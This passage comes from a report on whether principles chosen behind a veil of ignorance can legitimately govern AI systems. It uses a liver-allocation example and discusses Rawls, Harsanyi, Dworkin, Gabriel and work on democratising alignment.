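The participants in Weidinger and colleagues' studies were British residents who regularly take online surveys. They played for a bonus of up to £1.50, but the researchers paid everyone the full amount at the end so that generous people wouldn't lose out. The other three "players" were always bots, though only people in study 4 knew it. These conditions don't invalidate the comparison between the two groups, but a choice about a few virtual trees is weak evidence of what people would choose for a hospital or a welfare office.

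The AI also plays a small part, since participants would have made much the same choice about a government grant or a hired worker. Weidinger and colleagues told PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they would like to test other AI applications and learn whether the results hold across more regions and cultures. In their paper, they suggest varying how capable the assistant is and who owns it. Ownership could change the results considerably, since people may feel entitled to what their own machine produces.

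There is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues describe the results of earlier veil experiments in Sweden, India, Korea, Poland and the United States as fairly stable across cultures. Those experiments were about income and inequality, though, and people may not treat an organ or a place in a queue as they treat money. Someone who has waited years for a liver may also find it much harder to set aside her own position than a student who has yet to draw a slip of paper.

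## Whether a rule chosen behind the veil can count as the public's choice

Suppose a hospital asks a philosopher what rule people behind a veil of ignorance would choose for allocating livers, adopts her answer, and tells patients that they would have agreed to it. The four invented patients from the start of the report illustrate what her answer might be. The table lists how many of the next five years each would live, depending on who gets the one available liver.

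| Who gets the liver | Years lived by A, B, C and D | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 1, 3, 2 | 2.375 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 4.5, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5, 1, 4.9, 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5, 1, 3, 4.6 | 2.275 | 0.5 |

Harsanyi's chooser would give the liver to B, as the benefit rule does. A chooser who followed maximin would give it to A, as the need rule does. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, its announcement runs together four claims:

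- The rule is fair, meaning that it doesn't favour anyone for a bad reason.
- The rule is correct, meaning that it picks the person who ought to get the liver.
- The rule represents the public, meaning that it reflects what people think.
- The rule is legitimate, meaning that the hospital had the right to impose it.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. A coin toss may be fair without reflecting anyone's opinion, and a parliament can legitimately enact a foolish law.

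### Fairness and correctness

Fairness is the veil's greatest strength, because nobody behind it can tailor the rule to her own advantage. Gabriel describes principles chosen this way as fair by hypothesis, because they don't unduly favour some people over others.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that ignorance does more than stop people from rigging the rule. Rawls's choosers play safe because they don't know what talents they have, while some people who know their talents would prefer riskier principles. If those principles are obviously unfair, Rawls can reject them for that reason and doesn't need the veil. If they aren't, the veil is doing more than removing unfair options, and Rawls has to explain why it should. The hospital's philosopher has the same problem. If giving the liver to B is plainly unfair to A, she can say why without the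 veil, and if it isn't, a cautious chooser's reluctance doesn't make it unfair.

A choice made behind the veil can also leave out some ideas of fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, follows the philosopher John Broome in arguing that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to such decisions. Suppose the choice is only between B and D, and their claims are proportional to the years they would gain, 3.5 for B and 2.6 for D. A lottery weighted by their claims gives B a 57% chance. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient gains 1.56 years on average from the lottery and 1.75 from a rule that always picks B, so she rejects the lottery. On Broome's account, always picking B is unfair to D, who has no chance of being picked despite a claim about three-quarters as strong as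 B's.

Whether a rule chosen behind the veil is correct depends on what makes any moral rule correct. Moral realists think moral facts exist independently of how anyone reasons about them, so a choice behind the veil is at best evidence of what those facts are. Rawls was a constructivist and thought principles are correct because the right procedure leads to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* points out that he called his principles objective and "most reasonable" but never "true".

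On either view, somebody has to get the procedure right. Rawls and Harsanyi described it differently, and although Rawls didn't intend maximin to apply to single organs, the table shows how much the result can depend on the description. Dworkin adds that Rawls's choosers pick from a short list of theories, and that Rawls himself did not doubt that a much longer list would contain a better theory than his own. The hospital can therefore say that its rule is the best of those it considered, given certain assumptions. This is worth knowing, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the rule is correct.

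### One chooser is enough

Choosing a rule behind Rawls's veil doesn't draw on anyone's actual opinion about how to allocate livers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, all the choosers behind the veil have the same information and motives, so they have nothing to negotiate. One chooser would reach the same result as a million, because they all reason identically.

Suppose 80% of people in one town want young patients to get donor livers first, and 80% in another want age to make no difference. A vote would give the towns different rules. But if the towns have the same diseases and the same supply of livers, people choosing behind the veil would pick the same rule for both, and that rule would stay the same even if every resident switched views.

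A rule that ignores people's rankings altogether meets four of Arrow's five conditions. It fails only the one that ties the result to what people want, which requires the collective ranking to put one option above another whenever everyone does.

Rawls's defenders can reply that his veil is still social in an important sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that earlier philosophers relied on one impartial person's judgment, while Rawls imagined a general agreement among representatives of all of a society's adult members. Each representative must consider someone who will live under the rule, and can refuse terms that would be unbearable for that person even if they raise the average. This does represent people, but as a trustee represents a child, by looking after her interests whatever she thinks about them. The hospital said that adults would agree with it, and a trustee's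 judgment is poor evidence of that.

Harsanyi's version takes more of the residents' preferences into account, because his chooser takes on the tastes of whoever she becomes. If people in one town hate being on heavy medication and people in the other barely mind it, patients who would need a lot of it after a transplant may rank lower in the first town. But the residents' political opinions, such as whether drinkers should go to the back of the queue, still don't count. They concern how society should treat other people, which is the question Harsanyi's calculation is supposed to answer. They can affect the result only indirectly, for instance if a rule upsets people so much that it makes their own lives worse.

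In experiments with the veil, real participants keep their moral and political views while they choose. They disagree, so researchers have to count their choices. A large survey of this kind could represent the public's judgments with some of the self-interest removed, but like any other survey, it would need a representative sample and a voting rule.

### An agreement that nobody made

The hospital might concede that its rule doesn't reflect what patients think now, but insist that they would have agreed to it before they knew who they were. Dworkin's best-known objection is to this appeal to hypothetical consent. An actual contract is in itself a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their interests when they signed. Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract doesn't provide even a weaker reason of this kind, because "it is no contract at all".

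Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because she knows she is about to win. She would certainly have agreed to abandon the hand if someone had raised the possibility before the game. But pointing this out is only a vivid way of arguing that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. If she can answer that argument, the fact that she would have agreed gives her no further reason to abandon the hand.

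In a second example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100, but luckily for her, nobody makes an offer. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. No court should force her to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest to explain the mistake. A bet is in someone's antecedent interest if the odds are good given what she knows when she makes it, and in her actual interest if she wins. Before a race, someone with a ticket on an outsider might gladly sell it for twice what she paid, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it at that price when the horse is about to win. The benefit rule may well have been in patient A's antecedent interest before she fell ill. Now it means she will probably die within months so that B can live for years, and it is hard to see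 why odds she never accepted should settle the matter.

Dworkin thinks imagined consent does count in one kind of case. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion if he were awake, because this shows what he was inclined to want at that moment. But most patients on a waiting list are awake, so the hospital can ask them whether they agree.

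### Reasons instead of a contract

Rawls anticipated the question of why anyone should care about an agreement that never took place. He answered, in a passage Dworkin quotes, that we already accept the conditions built into the original position, or that philosophical argument could persuade us to. The veil is then a way of organising reasons. If a patient agrees that her wealth shouldn't affect her claim to a liver, the veil helps her see what follows. It gives her much less reason to accept a rule that depends on some other condition, such as ignoring how long people have waited, until someone defends that condition to her.

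Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent against two objections. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because people in a fair situation would choose them. Critics often assume the reverse, that idealised choosers would pick certain principles because those principles are just, which makes the choice redundant. Stark also points out that most moral duties never depended on actual consent. A ban on needless harm applies to people whether or not they agree to it, so the fact that hypothetical consent isn't a contract is no objection to a theory of such duties.

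Stark, however, agrees with Dworkin about enforcement. If someone weeds your garden without asking, he can't take $25 from you just because you would have agreed to pay it. She concludes that hypothetical consent can justify principles, but the right to force people to follow them must come from somewhere else. Rawls himself relied on a separate duty to support just institutions.

Stark calls principles "legitimate" if they are justified in this way, and notes that the philosopher A. John Simmons disputes that usage. If legitimacy means the right to impose a rule, her own argument implies that hypothetical consent doesn't provide it. This seems right for organ allocation. France might have a better rule for allocating livers than the UK, but that wouldn't give French officials the right to run the UK's waiting list.

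Another reply to Dworkin is that people may endorse the rule once they live under it, as some participants in the harvest experiments did when their positions changed. Later endorsement is actual consent, so his objection doesn't apply to it. But the rule's authority then comes from the endorsement rather than the veil, and the hospital has to check that people do endorse it. Asking patients some years later would overstate support, because those who did worst under the rule may have died.

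Joining the waiting list is a poor substitute for explicit consent to the allocation rule, though officials might also argue that it counts as tacit consent. Someone who will die without a liver and has few other ways to get one isn't expressing an opinion about the rule when she signs up. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and observe that people typically don't explicitly consent to policy decisions based on their data and rarely have good ways to challenge them.

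### Three routes to principles for AI

Gabriel treats the veil as one of three ways to find fair principles for AI when people hold different moral beliefs. Another is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example, since some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. But rights with wider support tend to give less guidance. Most people accept rights against being harmed, but these don't help a designer decide which of two patients should get a liver. Rights to health care and other goods would help her more but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what they meant.

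The veil could produce more specific principles. Gabriel thinks people behind it would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to keep some control. They might also insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that helps run public services.

The remaining route is social choice, which includes adding up people's preferences and voting on principles after a public discussion. A vote can show that people have endorsed the principles, as well as that there are good reasons for them, and Gabriel thinks this can make the principles binding in a way they otherwise wouldn't be. He suggests that weaker AI may not need this endorsement, but that systems making decisions for a whole country, which would include a national organ score, may need it. In a separate essay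 on justice, Gabriel argues that AI used in a society's basic institutions must also support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off, so winning a vote wouldn't be enough.

In the later paper *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, the critic of the Rawlsian collision rule, describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two popular aims for AI: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither takes seriously the need to justify what the system does to those parties. For example, a patient might ask an AI assistant to make her sound sicker than she is in a letter to the transplant team. The assistant could do what she intends, but other patients on the list have claims too. On this account, the assistant should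 follow principles that come from a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that people should actively endorse the principles.

This is a plausible account of what patients can ask of a system that ranks them. But it depends almost entirely on which processes are fair, and on why a process that includes the public should have more authority than a panel of ethicists.

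### Experts or the public

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for letting the public decide. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote about whose views count.) The paper starts from a gap in the available justifications. We could justify imposing a rule by showing that it was right, but nobody can do this because reasonable people disagree about which rule is right, and even about whether there is a right answer. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill the gap by giving everyone affected a say.

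Some supporters appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that the public would make better decisions than experts. But the theorem applies to experts too. If eleven ethicists vote independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If 1,001 members of the public vote independently and are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and with 5,001 members it is right over 99% of the time. The comparison therefore depends on how competent and independent the voters are, which nobody knows. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but doubt about that is part of the reason for turning to democracy.

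A different argument is that experts who impose their rule through an AI system coerce the people who use it. Steingrüber and Baum list four things that this argument has to establish:

1. It is possible to coerce people through the values built into an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Experts have no way to prevent or justify it themselves.

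Whether people face coercion depends on their alternatives. An AI assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to a shop. It might coerce people if everybody had to shop through it. A national liver list is closer to that, because a patient can't switch to another list. The state also forbids her to buy an organ, so it does more than decline to help. This matters because a critic could say that merely refusing her an organ isn't coercion, since she had no prior right to it.

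It is also hard to argue that the coercion is unjustified while claiming to be unsure about morality in general. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people may be surer that coercion needs a justification than they are about most moral questions. Even so, experts might have a justification that doesn't require certainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each moral theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is right. Suppose an ethicist thinks there is a 60% chance that livers should go by benefit and a 40% chance that they should go by need, and scores the two patients like this:

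| Patient | Score if benefit is right | Score if need is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |

She should give the liver to A, even though she thinks the benefit rule is more likely to be right. The method is a sensible way for one person to handle her doubts, but Gabriel points out that she would still have to convince people who assign different probabilities. A colleague who is 90% sure of the benefit rule would give the liver to B, and the method doesn't determine whose probabilities they should use.

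A democratic justification has two problems of its own. Every democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, for example that votes should be equal, and someone who reasonably rejects them may have no reason to accept the result. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Nearly everyone might accept that hospitals shouldn't sell livers to the highest bidder, but that principle doesn't decide between A and B. A rule detailed enough to decide between them goes beyond what everyone accepts, so it again imposes some people's values on others.

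Experts may be able to prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose between AI systems with different values. This could work for chatbots but not for livers, because two waiting lists with different rules would still compete for the same organs, and somebody would have to decide how to divide them. The argument from coercion is therefore stronger for public control over organ allocation than over most software.

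Steingrüber and Baum conclude that consulting only experts or only the public may not be enough. One of their suggestions is to ask the public which considerations matter and then let experts add any the public missed.

### The rule for choosing rules

The bootstrapping problem is a version of an old regress. A vote needs a voting rule, and if people choose that rule by voting, they need another rule for that vote. Buchanan and Tullock recognised this "infinite regression" (quoted in Abramowitz and Mattei's *Social Mechanism Design*, 2022) and turned to unanimity to avoid it. If everybody agrees on a rule, nobody has imposed it on anybody else, so it doesn't need an earlier rule to authorise it. Later decisions needn't be unanimous, as long as everyone agreed on how to make them.

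Behind Rawls's veil, unanimity is automatic because all the choosers are alike. But this unanimity can't stop the regress, because unanimity gives a rule authority when people who could have objected chose not to, and the choosers behind the veil are copies of one imagined person. Among real people, unanimity is almost impossible to reach. A single holdout could keep an old liver rule in force, even though the patients it harms never agreed to it either.

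Abramowitz and Mattei think the regress is harmless in practice, because people's preferences about rules, and about rules for choosing rules, follow a few principles and don't become endlessly complicated. They also look for decisions that people will accept even if they preferred another outcome. If two of three friends prefer one restaurant and the third prefers another but accepts majority rule, all three accept the decision. The same is true if 60 of 100 people vote for the benefit rule and the other 40 accept majority rule.

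Agreement on a procedure is a much more realistic goal than unanimous agreement on a rule, but people may not accept any common procedure. With 100 voters, there are 50 possible thresholds for approving a change, from a bare majority to unanimity. If each person accepts only one threshold, the most popular might have just two supporters. Real opinions are unlikely to be so scattered. A more likely problem is that a group that keeps losing stops accepting majority rule.

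Designers still have moral decisions to make even when everyone accepts the voting rule. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments only moves these decisions, often to where they are harder to see. They credit Seth Baum with the underlying point about whose views count (standing), how those views are measured, and how they are combined (aggregation).

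Their main example is a program that has to decide whether to remove the wartime photograph "Napalm Girl" from a social media site. Leaving it up has two points in its favour (the picture is historically important and in the public domain) and one against (it shows a naked child). Removing it has one point in its favour (it protects the child's dignity) and one against (it suppresses a historical document). If the program counts points in favour, it leaves the picture up. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is acceptable. Asking the public about history and dignity wouldn't show which of these methods the program should use.

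The veil also moves moral decisions to whoever sets up the choice. In the liver table, somebody decided to count years of life without considering their quality, to stop counting after five years, and to leave out how long people had waited. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject methods that combine judgments, but they ask designers to make their assumptions explicit, let people challenge the results, and remain willing to change the system.

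### Drafting behind the veil, deciding in public

These arguments suggest using the veil to draft rules and then relying on actual votes, appeals and revisions to authorise one. Gabriel's three routes can work together in this way. For the UK's liver list, the process might be:

1. Parliament sets limits that already have very broad support, such as a ban on selling places or ranking patients by race.
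2. A drafting group with patients and doctors on it works out what people would choose behind the veil, and publishes its assumptions.
3. The public debates the drafts and votes on them.
4. Patients can appeal against their scores.
5. The rule expires after a fixed period unless a review and a new vote renew it.

In the example with four patients, the drafting group would propose the need rule and the benefit rule. It would also have a good objection to the utility rule, because giving the liver to C leads to a lower average than giving it to B and doesn't improve the minimum. Anyone who still favours C needs a reason that has nothing to do with how long the four patients live. The veil is useful here because it shows which disagreements are left for people to vote on, even though it doesn't settle the matter.

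The group shouldn't control the ballot, though. A vote between need and benefit would be easy to count, but suppose 100 voters also care about waiting time:

- 45 people put the longest wait first.
- 30 people rank the rules benefit, longest wait, need.
- 25 people rank them need, longest wait, benefit.

The longest-wait rule beats the benefit rule by 70 to 30 and the need rule by 75 to 25, so it is the Condorcet winner. Neither draft includes it, because having waited a long time doesn't change how many years a patient has left. If the drafting group kept it off the ballot, the vote would give public authority to a rule that most people like less. The group should explain its objections to the longest-wait rule and let people vote for it anyway.

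An actual vote would also provide a partial veil. Most voters don't know whether they will ever need a liver, so they resemble Buchanan and Tullock's constitution-makers more than they resemble patients. Unlike the owner of the painting, they would actually have been asked in advance. If patient A had voted before she fell ill, the hospital could tell her that she had a say in the rule, which it can't tell her now.

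This veil is thinner for people who already have liver disease. They know the most about the subject and have the most at stake, but they are too few to affect a national vote. Giving them places in the drafting group partly makes up for their small numbers. Their votes could also count for more, as the staff's did in the food charity's system, but somebody would have to decide how much more.

Voters who lose haven't consented to the winning rule, so the process doesn't solve the bootstrapping problem. Its authority comes from Parliament and majority voting, which most people in the UK already accept. That is probably the best available answer for someone who loses one vote and may win the next. It is weaker for patients with a rare disease, who could lose every vote and so depend more on appeals and the limits set in advance.

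The hardest case is a conflict between the vote and the draft. Suppose most people vote to put former drinkers last, and the drafting group finds that nobody would choose this behind the veil. The vote doesn't authorise anything if the draft always prevails, and the draft is only advice if the vote always does. A reasonable compromise is to let the vote prevail within the limits set in advance, after officials have published an answer to the drafting group's objections. Parliament would have to decide beforehand whether past drinking, like race, is a forbidden ground, and people will disagree about that too. Baum and Slavkovik mention another possible safeguard for medical triage, letting a doctor's judgment or a stakeholder representative's veto block some decisions.

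Appeals would let a patient show that the program used the wrong data or ignored something important about her case. Livers don't keep for long, so a panel would have to hear most appeals before an organ became available. Every successful appeal moves somebody else down the list, and that person won't be at the hearing, so the panel needs a member who represents the other patients. An appeal can't correct a bad rule, but if young patients repeatedly complained that the score counts only five years of survival, the next review would have evidence that the cap was a problem.

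Revision matters because voters and philosophers can both be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. An expiry date forces officials to defend the rule again even if nobody has organised a campaign against it. But a patient near the top of the list under the old rule could drop a long way under the new one. The review could protect patients already on the list for a time, but newer patients would then wait longer for the rule the public has just chosen.
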